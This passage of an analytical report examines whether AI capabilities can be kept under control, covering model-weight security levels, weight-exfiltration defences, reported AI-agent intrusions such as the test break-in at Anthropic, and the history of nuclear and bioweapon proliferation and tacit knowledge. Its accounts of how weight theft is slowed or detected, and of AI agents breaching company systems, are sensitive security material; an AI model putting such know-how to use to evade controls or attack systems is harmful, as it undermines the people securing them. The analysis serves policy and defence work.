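| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

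Even SL5, the highest security level RAND describes, leaves some risk of theft. RAND defines it as security that could plausibly stop "most" government operations to steal model weights. If it stopped nine out of ten and a government tried once a year, the weights would have about a 35% chance of going ten years without being stolen.

Companies mostly publish security commitments rather than test results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some have committed to withstanding cybercrime syndicates and insiders (roughly SL3), while others have made no public commitment on security. It also warned that AI data centres may be unable to resist the best-resourced attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's safety framework, which calls only for protection in line with SL2 for a model that gives a certain amount of help with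 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer reasons that the people who would benefit most from such a model have few resources and are therefore unlikely to steal it.

This reasoning assumes that the thief and the eventual user are the same. LLaMA is a counterexample, since whoever posted it made it available to everyone. A capable group could steal a model for its own reasons and then sell it, publish it or lose it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) raises the possibility that an adversary could strip the safeguards from stolen weights and redistribute the model at scale. If this is realistic, the developer should secure the weights against the strongest actor that might pass them on, and SL2 looks too low.

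No one has a complete design for SL5 yet. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft, published in March 2026 with advice from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others. The goal is for companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Under the draft, companies would keep the weights in enclaves on a network with no outside connection, let only approved code run there, and require two people to authorise any critical operation. The draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and new hardware. The protections in current AI chips fall short in several ways, and chip makers do not usually design against physical attack.

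One of the draft's proposals is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. Because the weights are so large, this would slow a thief down even after every other defence had failed. At one megabit per second, a terabyte takes about three months to copy. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* also aims to slow theft, by checking that a model's outputs are what the model should have produced, so that a thief cannot easily hide stolen data among them. The method is intended to stretch a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years, which would give the owner time to notice.

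These measures do little to protect research methods. A later RAND report points out that insights into how to build better models are spread across code, documents, conversations and people, so they are much harder to contain than a set of files. People are also a weak point in protecting the weights. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough for SL5 without the government's help. Official vetting has failed before. It cleared Fuchs, and it did not prevent the loss of hacking tools from the NSA.

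### Whether AI is making theft more likely

The annual theft rate is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the share that succeed. AI could raise both, because a hacking program doesn't get tired and costs far less than a team of experts. But AI could also help owners fix the security flaws that thieves exploit. If attempts became five times as common while the chance of each one succeeding fell to a third of what it was, the theft rate would still rise by two thirds.

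The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, evaluated Mythos in April 2026. PYMNTS's *Uninvited Users Access Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that the institute found the model could sometimes plan and carry out multi-stage intrusions, though its success rate was limited. An inconsistent attacker can still be dangerous if it can easily try again. An attacker that succeeds in a tenth of its attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, if the attempts are independent and failures do not alert the defender.

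On 11 June 2026 US Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos had needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. The remark spread online as news of a hostile breach, but Constantin's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) reported that it referred to an authorised test. An unnamed US official then told the Associated Press that the model had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in the same time, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026). The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reported that the NSA declined to comment.

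The public has a senator's account of what a general told him and a narrower account from an anonymous official. Both support the view that AI speeds up the search for flaws, even in systems that people have tried hard to protect, but neither includes a success rate for outsiders, who would first have to get into networks that are normally separate from the internet.

A test on an AI company came closer to a real theft. In October 2026 Cathedral, a start-up that develops cyber operations for the US military, disclosed that it had broken into Anthropic. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers failed to get in after a few days of trying, and that its AI agents then succeeded within 12 hours by going through other companies' business software. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and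 IT systems. It said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had cut off access the same day, and that the agents had not touched its source code or model weights. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of its reward programme for reporting flaws. Together with the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, this is strong evidence that AI can now do a substantial part of a real intrusion. But Cathedral's agents did not reach the weights, and a company can do a great deal to separate those from its outer systems.

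Defenders answer that they are using the same tools, often before attackers do. Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Participants in Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, according to Anthropic figures cited by IBTimes UK. Mythos also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. Each repair removes a flaw that any attacker could use, including those who had already found it and kept it secret. For that reason, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives protested against the June order, the Associated Press reported. They wrote that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", so withholding them would hurt defenders while adversaries kept using other models.

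The argument is strongest for organisations that can fix the flaws they find. A flaw reported by a model remains open until someone writes a repair and every user installs it, and Lindner expects small companies to fall behind. Better software also does little to stop a trusted employee like Fuchs. Over the next few years, software flaws may well become harder to exploit at an AI company with a large security staff, making its suppliers and employees the easier route for theft.

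Giving the tools to more defenders also increases the number of people who can leak them. Glasswing grew from about 40 companies to roughly 200 organisations in less than two months. If the new members have as many people with access, on average, as the old ones, and those people are equally careful, the leak rate is about five times as high. Anthropic can accept that risk with a hosted model because it can cut off an intruder once it finds one. If Glasswing's members had received the weights, a single leak could have made Mythos impossible to recall, as happened with LLaMA.

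## Whether a leaked design is enough: know-how that is hard to copy

The second premise of the argument against lasting control is that whatever leaks is enough for others to use the technology. The leak of LLaMA supports this premise, since hobbyists had the model running on their laptops within weeks. But Soviet scientists, who received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs in 1945, needed four more years to build one. Much of the difference may come from tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by practice.

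### What bomb designers could not write down

Two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, MacKenzie and Spinardi, made the best-known argument that nuclear weapons depend on such skill. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they claimed that if design work stopped and no new generation learned it from the old, the weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". Anyone who wanted them again would have to go through something like the original invention. The argument draws on the history of Los Alamos, interviews with designers, and the record of other countries' programmes. MacKenzie reprinted it a year later in *Knowing Machines*.

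By April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber could explain the idea of an atomic bomb to new recruits at Los Alamos in five lectures. Oppenheimer had thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems, and the first staffing plan provided for 43 people. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. This was partly because the laboratory had taken on the purification of plutonium, but many of the newcomers worked on practical jobs that the physicists had expected to be simple, such as casting metals that hardly anyone had handled before and making explosives more precisely than any army or mining company had required.

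MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. Designers by then relied on computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said the programs left out important physics. They considered a prediction within 25% of the measured explosive yield pretty good, and deciding which results to trust took what they called judgment. A new designer needed about five years alongside older colleagues to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and in the late 1980s the country had about fifty good designers. One had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook and couldn't. The factories needed judgment too, and designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, received 150 to 200 queries a month for each weapon system about whether a part with a small nick or scratch would still work.

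The table, which uses MacKenzie's approximate dates, does not show that countries that started with more written knowledge built their bombs faster. They should have if written knowledge were enough.

| Country | What it had from earlier programmes | Years from start to first atomic test | Years from first atomic to first hydrogen test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nothing | 3 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | Fuchs's description of the American bomb | 4 | 4 |
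| United Kingdom | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos | 5 | 5 |
| France | Physicists who had helped to make bomb fuel, but not bombs | 5 | 8 |
| China | Soviet training and equipment, and some shredded but legible design notes | 9 | 3 |

The Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy the American bomb, and both needed far more people than they had planned. Khariton, the Soviet design chief, asked for 70 people to staff his first laboratory. Officials asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. He later said that information from the spy Klaus Fuchs had not much reduced the volume of experiments, because his staff had to repeat all the American ones. The bomb they built was very close to the American design. The British veterans of Los Alamos wrote a manual from memory, hoping it would spare them the laborious work of the original project.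 Early plans for a British research establishment foresaw fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, over a thousand of them on the weapon itself. The British also changed the core of the design twice.

Livermore had the best access to written knowledge of any newcomer, since its cleared staff could read what Los Alamos had produced. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and one left the tower that had held the device standing. But Livermore had deliberately tried a different approach from Los Alamos, so its failures are weaker evidence that copying is hard than they seem.

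### Objections to the argument

The years in the table cover more than design work, because every country listed also had to make its own bomb fuel. MacKenzie concedes that nobody knows how long the design would have taken if the fuel had already been available. If the shortage of uranium set the date of the first Soviet test, the four years are weak evidence of how useful Fuchs's description was. Britain also took longer than the Soviet Union despite having people with first-hand experience, which a theory about skill does not easily explain. MacKenzie attributes this partly to Britain's smaller resources and to other government bodies that refused to release skilled staff. That is plausible, but it means that money and priority can matter more than skill carried over from an earlier project.

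It is also unclear whether the knowledge the newcomers lacked was tacit. A physicist who cannot cast a metal may need years of practice, or just a metallurgist with the right handbook. MacKenzie thinks the historical record suggests that practice was needed, but calls this conclusion tentative because the historians who wrote that record were not trying to distinguish between the two.

Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to stress their own judgment. If only experienced people can judge a weapon, that is a good argument for letting them continue testing. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgment, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to emphasize their programs instead.

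A more serious limitation is that nearly all the people interviewed had worked on advanced weapons, which are small, light and sensitive to slight errors. Simple bombs are more forgiving. As far as MacKenzie could establish, the first test of every programme outside the United States had succeeded. North Korea's first test came later, in 2006, and produced less than a kiloton, well below what its government had told China to expect. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly, as South Africa had to some extent done. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts the Nth Country Experiment, in which Livermore asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from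 public sources. The hydrogen bomb also seems to depend less on tacit skill, at least for a country that already has an atomic bomb, since three of the four countries that followed the United States moved from the atomic to the hydrogen bomb faster than it had.

"Uninvention" therefore applies best to a modern arsenal. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought it would take perhaps two generations. Even then, a government that wanted to rebuild the weapons would still have the textbooks and would know from the start that it could be done. Ritchie (2023) makes a more modest version of the argument in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, listing the erosion of tacit knowledge as one of several changes that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

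In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis argues that missing skill is a "show slower", not a "show stopper". A programme without the necessary skill will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, so the practical question for a government worried about a leak is how much time this gives it.

### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan's customers had a leaked design, and they could also buy parts and ask their supplier questions. If even this kind of leak was not enough, the second premise is doubtful.

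The centrifuge design that Khan took from Urenco was hard to build. The machine had several rotors joined by flexible bellows, and it had to spin up through speeds at which it vibrated violently. Pakistan's engineers had been planning a simpler machine with a single rotor, which stayed below those speeds. When they switched to Khan's design, they had to change all their enrichment plans, and because Pakistani industry could not make many of the parts, they had to build a network of foreign suppliers. The programme also suffered from rivalry between the uranium and plutonium teams and from the government's failure to supervise Khan.

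Kemp estimates that this machine took six years, against an average of two for simpler home-grown ones. The four-year difference probably overstates any delay caused by the theft. Pakistan had less industry than many of the countries in the comparison, so it might have been slow with a simple machine too, and a machine with several rotors can do more enrichment than one with a single rotor. Still, given Kemp's estimate, it is hard to argue that the stolen plans saved much time.

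Pakistan later received a bomb design as well. According to American officials, China gave it detailed plans of a warhead that China had already tested, and Dennis cites press reports that enough enriched uranium for two bombs came with the plans in 1982. Pakistani engineers still took several years to master the design. Dennis concludes that the gift barely sped up the programme, but the evidence does not quite support this, because the engineers might have taken even longer without it.

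Khan's customers did worse than Pakistan. He said that Iran and Libya "didn't have the required infrastructure" or the trained people. Iran recognised that the centrifuge was a poor design but, according to Montgomery, could not test one based on a new design until 2009, more than twenty years after its first dealings with the network. Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have run it, and points out that Muammar Gaddafi, the country's ruler, often bought advanced weapons that nobody in his forces could use. Libya also may not have tried very hard, since Gaddafi perhaps wanted the programme mainly as something to bargain away.

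Customers who bought the same design were also easier to catch, because intelligence services knew which parts to look for and learned about the buyers' plans by investigating the supplier. Knowing the machines helped saboteurs attack Iran's enrichment plant, including with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges there. A country that had quietly developed its own design would have given foreign services fewer clues.

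The political scientist Matthew Kroenig disagrees. In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), he argues that transfers like Khan's speed proliferation because recipients can skip stages of design, save money and learn from more experienced scientists. Four of the twelve recipients in his tally of nuclear transfers ended up with weapons, a far higher share than among the world's other states. But this comparison is biased in his favor, because most other states never tried to build a bomb, while governments that seek centrifuges already want one. Montgomery also sees a bias in the opposite direction, since the governments that seek help are often those least able to use it. The two scholars may also have different kinds of help in mind. A government that sends engineers to work beside the recipient's own passes on tacit knowledge, which a smuggler's crate of used parts does not contain.

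North Korea is the customer that best fits Kroenig's reading. It chose the better of Pakistan's designs, moved quickly to make the parts itself and was probably doing so by 2009. It also ordered aluminium tubes, though, whose dimensions revealed the design, and Montgomery thinks foreign governments could have made better use of that clue. But the network did not help North Korea get its first bomb sooner, because the 2006 test used plutonium that the country had produced without Khan. North Korea instead gained a second source of bomb fuel and a larger stockpile. Khan's design was thus most useful to the customer that already had an experienced nuclear industry, a strong motive and a habit of making its own equipment.

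### Biological weapons

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed scientists from biological weapons programmes, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that skill and the way people organise their work have mattered more in these programmes than access to materials or equipment. Many people expect know-how to be less of a barrier in biology than in other fields, because the materials are cheap and the equipment has ordinary uses.

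Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had thousands of members, a great deal of money and several people with scientific training. In the early 1990s it tried repeatedly to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax, but it is not known to have harmed anyone with either. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that its members lacked hands-on experience with these agents and were unlikely to gain it in a secretive group that valued loyalty above competence. A simpler explanation for part of the failure is that the anthrax turned out to be a harmless vaccine strain, so the sect had also either failed to obtain the right material or not known that it needed to.

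Aum Shinrikyo failed to make effective biological weapons, but it made the nerve agent sarin and killed more than twenty people with it in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The group had the same leaders in both efforts, so general incompetence does not explain the failure. The difference suggests that know-how is specific to a technology and that a small group's prospects depend heavily on whom it happens to recruit.

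The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for more than sixty years and employed tens of thousands of people at its height, but Ouagrham-Gormley stresses how much it depended on teams whose members had worked together for a long time. When a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan took over an anthrax weapon developed elsewhere, the written procedures were not enough, and specialists from the original sites had to move there to adapt the work to local conditions. Secrecy made this harder because officials kept scientists from talking to colleagues who could have helped them.

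A state could not arm itself on that scale from a stolen file, but it could try to hire scientists with the know-how. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid for civilian research by its former weapons scientists, partly to keep them from looking for other employers. The anthrax letters of 2001 suggest a further limit to Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. If the FBI identified the right man, a single specialist with a career's experience killed five people without a team.

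### Skills that people can buy

What counts as tacit knowledge changes over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a reaction for copying DNA that biologists now use every day. In its early years, a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Manufacturers have since built that skill into a machine, so a newcomer only has to learn to operate the machine. Similarly, hardly anyone in the 1930s could build a particle accelerator without help from a student of the inventor, but today a factory can order one.

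Sociologists call this black-boxing, and it also happened to parts of bomb-making. In 1944 a group of women at Los Alamos, many of them scientists' wives, worked through the physics of an explosion on mechanical calculators. By the mid-1990s, MacKenzie notes, anyone could buy a computer as fast as the ones the weapons laboratories used in the early 1970s, as well as commercial software descended from some of the laboratories' programs.

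Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq's nuclear weapons programme bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and other equipment from companies in at least seven countries, and it had plenty of computers and trained staff. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi, Iraqi engineers still needed time to learn to use what they had bought, and the war stopped the programme before they had solved all the problems of making bomb fuel or designing a weapon. Nobody can therefore say whether they were two years away from a bomb or ten.

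Black-boxing also helps the people who run controls, at least for a while. It is hard to license a skill that thousands of technicians have, but if only a few companies make a machine, they can refuse an order or report it. Foreign governments intercepted some of the electrical equipment that Iraq tried to buy. This advantage shrinks as more companies make the machine or second-hand ones come onto the market.

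### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

Language models might reduce the skill needed for laboratory work in general, as the PCR machine did for one reaction. The best evidence so far comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had access to a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that is not known to cause disease. They were told what to achieve but not how. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the ordinary internet and the other 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind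 and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five with internet access but no AI (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from about 0.25 to 2.6, so the result is consistent with AI hindering participants or helping them considerably. The researchers had designed the trial for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they observed, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual approximation, a new trial would need around 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

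Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. These results most likely reflect a modest benefit from AI.

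Before the trial, the researchers expected that keeping cells alive would be difficult, because people usually learn it from a mentor. But 55.3% of the internet group managed it, as did 68.8% of the AI group, which finished about six days sooner. The models helped least with analysing DNA sequences, where they often gave wrong answers. The trial therefore offers little support for the idea that tacit skill was what AI could not convey. Factual errors by the models were part of what held the AI group back, and later models may well make fewer of them. But participants in both groups rated YouTube above any single model, perhaps because watching a task teaches more than reading about it, and those who used the models most did no better than the rest.

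The trial cannot settle the question for the models of late 2026, for two reasons. First, the models have changed. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 arrived only when about two weeks remained, and Anthropic announced Mythos more than seven months after the trial ended. Second, people have had another year to learn how to get useful answers from a model. The participants had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

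In other respects, the trial was easier than working in secret would be. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one process. Still, about one in fifteen of the participants without AI taught themselves the three core tasks in eight weeks. If thousands of people tried, even a low success rate would mean quite a few learned them.

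### Why model weights are easier to use than blueprints

The recipient of a centrifuge plan still has to build the machine, whereas a file of model weights is already most of a working system. The developer's engineers may have relied on years of tacit skill to choose the training data and keep the training run stable, but the weights contain the results of that skill, and someone can run the model without knowing why the weights have the values they do. Khan's customers, by contrast, were hindered by not knowing why Urenco had chosen a certain material or dimension.

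A model file can also be copied exactly, and a simple program can confirm that the copy is identical. MacKenzie's designers worried that two weapons built to the same drawings might differ, because suppliers changed a material, new workers replaced the old or parts aged in storage. A stolen model is also easier to test. Someone who has one can ask it the same question a thousand times and see how often it fails, while American designers never had enough nuclear tests to check everything they wanted to.

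A thief who has only the file of weights still lacks some things. A leading model needs far more memory than a laptop has, so the thief must rent or own a cluster of advanced chips and have engineers who can spread the model across them. If the weights leak without the code that runs them, someone has to reconstruct that code. Volunteers did this quickly for LLaMA, whose design Meta had published, but a secret architecture would take longer. Developers also give a model search tools, memory and carefully tested instructions, and the model may perform much worse without them.

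Stealing a model's weights does not give the thief the developer's ability to make the next model. That ability depends on research methods and the experience of the people who use them. RAND considers these harder to contain than files, but they are also harder to steal in full. Stolen weights therefore provide a fixed capability, which is enough for someone who wants to break into a particular kind of computer system but not for a government that wants to keep up with the frontier.

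How much skill the user still needs depends on the task. In hacking, the model can supply much of it, as Cathedral's agents did when they got into Anthropic's business systems after the company's own researchers had failed. Tasks that end in a physical product leave more for people to do. Montgomery makes this point about 3-D printing, which some commentators expected to spread nuclear weapons. The file for a centrifuge part is as easy to copy as any other, but whoever prints it needs a suitable machine, a lot of practice and metal powders, some of which are already under export control. A building full of printed centrifuges would also give off as much heat as one full of ordinary centrifuges, and heat probably led analysts to a secret enrichment plant in North Korea.

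## Reproducing a technology without stealing it

A government without a leaked design or stolen files can still have its own scientists try to reproduce a technology. The third premise of the argument against lasting control is that somebody eventually will, and that each attempt will cost less than the last.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Demonstrating a new technology reveals that it works. After France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, American officials wanted to know how hard it would be for another country, the "Nth", to follow. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory set out to learn how far a newcomer could get with a good library and the knowledge that nuclear weapons work.

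Livermore gave the job to two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has collected papers that set out the rules. The physicists could read only unclassified literature. They had to communicate with their supervising committee in writing, so that no expert could give anything away by their expression.

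After three person-years of work, the team had designed a plutonium bomb, too big for a missile but small enough for an aeroplane or a truck. They thought they could have finished a simpler uranium weapon much sooner, but they found plutonium a more appealing problem. Two reviewers pointed out that a government in a hurry might not share that preference. A Livermore weapons designer eventually told the team that their bomb would have exploded with roughly the force of the one dropped on Hiroshima.

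The participants thought they had two advantages over the scientists of wartime Los Alamos. They could read twenty years of published research on explosives, shock waves and reactors, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. "We knew it could work," Dobson later said in an interview quoted by Nautilus. The experiment cannot show how much each advantage contributed. Designers who know a bomb is possible still have to do every calculation, but they have a good reason to keep going when one fails.

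The physicists also had help that a small country might lack. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and anonymous bomb designers worked out the result and sent it back. They could use Livermore's computers and library. They also noted some possible security leaks at the laboratory and in the open literature. All three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and James Frank, the designer who edited the experiment's report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it.

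Nobody built the bomb, so the experiment did not test the ability to cast metal and shape explosives, which had occupied many people at Los Alamos, or to produce the fuel. The laboratory estimated that a reactor and processing plants able to make 50 kilograms of plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for uranium and the salaries of several hundred people. The design had taken three person-years. Secrecy about the design therefore protected the cheapest part of the project, and a country that wanted a bomb would have spent nearly all its money and labour on the fuel.

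### How centrifuges came within reach

For nuclear weapons, then, the premise depends on whether other countries could learn to make bomb fuel themselves. The Manhattan Project hoped to make this fuel with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the lighter atoms a bomb needs separate from the heavier ones. It gave all the centrifuge work to one laboratory, under the physicist Jesse Beams. The machines kept breaking down, so the project dropped the method in 1944, and Americans concluded that centrifuges were not worth the effort.

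Beams's failure kept Americans away from the centrifuge for more than a decade, without anyone having to classify the idea, but the idea was workable. *Zippe's Centrifuges*, by the historian Wellerstein (2012), draws on Scott Kemp's research to recount how Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist held prisoner by the Soviet Union, got it to work with colleagues there in the early 1950s. They made a few changes to the bearings and the drive, using only techniques older than the Manhattan Project.

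The Soviet Union released Zippe in 1956, and he then showed people in Europe and the United States how to build centrifuges. His reports from the University of Virginia seem to have been unclassified. By 1960, when the US government tried to restrict the technology, West German and Dutch researchers were working on it openly, so an American rule would mainly have bound Americans. Because Zippe taught people his skills as well as telling them that centrifuges worked, this is a case of shared know-how as well as reproduction.

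The US government paid Union Carbide to estimate how long other countries would take to build a small, secret centrifuge plant for weapons. The company gave its estimates in a 1960 study, which the National Security Archive (2012) published, and revised them in 1964.

| Type of country | Examples given in 1960 | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, no knowledge of American work | 1964 estimate, some knowledge of American work |
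|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Non-industrial | Cuba, Egypt | 8 years, with help from an industrial country | Not possible alone | 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment |

Between the two studies, Union Carbide had built centrifuges itself. According to Kemp, a team of at most 15 people took 15 months to learn to make every part and run a set of connected machines. The team started from Zippe's design and had the support of American industry. Even so, the company's estimates for other countries were longer after this work than before it. In 1964 the company also estimated that keeping American work secret would delay an industrial country by about three years and an intermediate one by two.

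### Kemp's study and the replies to it

Half a century later, Kemp (2014) argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that the technical barrier had gone. He concluded that nearly any state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that export controls can reach. He drew on the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and the once-secret government studies, and, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran.

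Kemp argues that the centrifuge has stayed the same while the world's engineers and machine tools have improved. Technology that was state of the art in the 1950s had become ordinary by the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with a minimum of people and equipment, which many of today's developing countries could match. Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp's description of a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost perhaps as little as $20 million.

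A plant this small is also hard to find. Union Carbide estimated in 1960 that one would need about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or thousands for gaseous diffusion, the method the United States was using. Heat probably revealed North Korea's secret plant, but inspectors cannot count on detection.

Kemp does not want to abolish controls. He thinks they still hold back high-performance centrifuges and other ways of making bomb fuel, and that they make things harder for governments that run research badly, such as Libya's and possibly Iraq's. *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a largely sympathetic reply by Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, adds that a state without foreign suppliers has to spend time finding and fixing its own mistakes.

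The study has a weakness similar to the bias in Grimes's leak rates. Jenkins describes the twenty countries as states that built enrichment facilities, 13 of them without outside help, so the sample can show how little some successful countries needed but not what share of all countries would succeed. Several of them, such as Italy and Sweden, also had far more industry than the poorer states to which Kemp extends his conclusion. He bases this on his analysis of what the machine requires, which is reasonable but weaker evidence than a record of poor countries building one.

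Even if nearly any state can enrich uranium, only nine have nuclear weapons. Kemp argues that most states stop at being able to build them because they face no serious threat and value their ties with countries that oppose proliferation. Jenkins gives much of the credit to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. By his count in 2014, only nine treaty members were known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining, and all but Iraq and Syria chose to give it up, or were persuaded to, while still well short of a weapon.

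The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe focuses on supply instead. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) takes a state's wish for weapons as given and examines what happens once it starts looking for the means. *Article Review 136* (Early, 2020) summarises her argument that the balance of power and great-power rivalry determine how freely nuclear technology circulates. Gheorghe points out that only two states built a bomb in the late Cold War, and that since then one has acquired nuclear weapons and one has given them up.

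Such a count cannot separate strong controls from weak demand. A better test would be a state that badly wanted weapons, had modest industry and got no help from abroad. There are hardly any recent cases, because Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea all used the design Khan stole. Kemp has probably shown that a patient government with competent engineers does not need a supplier. It is much less certain whether a poor and badly organised one could manage alone.

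### How falling costs spread AI capabilities

In about two decades, the centrifuge went from a prisoner's invention to something many countries could build. AI capabilities come within reach faster because the cost of training a model to a given standard falls severalfold each year. That cost falls because newer chips deliver more computation per dollar and better algorithms need less computation for the same result.

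*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a model in which a developer's spending on computation determines how well its AI performs, and a given sum buys better performance every year. This has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that developers, including the biggest spenders, get better performance for the same money.

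Suppose a large AI company, a smaller firm and an individual each have a constant budget. The large company is the first to train a model with some dangerous capability. As the cost of training such a model falls, the smaller firm can afford to do the same, and eventually so can the individual. By then the large company has a considerably better model, but the original capability has spread.

The better model could help in defence, but Pilz and colleagues doubt this would work everywhere. In biology, it may not find a cure for a toxin designed by a somewhat weaker model. The leader's advantage also shrinks when a task has a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and their makers gained little from further progress, so anyone could catch up. If breaking into an ordinary office network has such a ceiling, any model that reaches it will be as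 useful for break-ins as the best one.

In practice, budgets grow. AI companies increased their spending on computation about thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, which let the leaders pull further ahead while older capabilities became cheap. Some dangerous capabilities may also need little computation from the start. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation of GPT-3, a language model from around the same time. A control based on the size of a training run would miss such specialised models.

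### How much time a higher cost buys

Suppose training a model with some capability costs C today, an outsider has a budget of B, and the cost falls by a factor of g every year. The outsider can afford it after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g) years.

The table gives the wait for a capability that costs $100 million today. Both rates of decline are assumptions at this point.

| Outsider's budget | Cost falls threefold a year | Cost falls sixfold a year |
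|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |
| $10 million | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| $1 million | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| $10,000 | 8.4 years | 5.1 years |

A control that doubles the cost, perhaps by forcing outsiders to buy smuggled chips, adds 7.6 months to every row in the first column and 4.6 months to every row in the second. Raising the cost tenfold adds 2.1 and 1.3 years respectively. To gain a full decade, the control would have to multiply the cost by about 59,000 at the slower rate or 60 million at the faster one, far more than any plausible tax, licence or export rule could.

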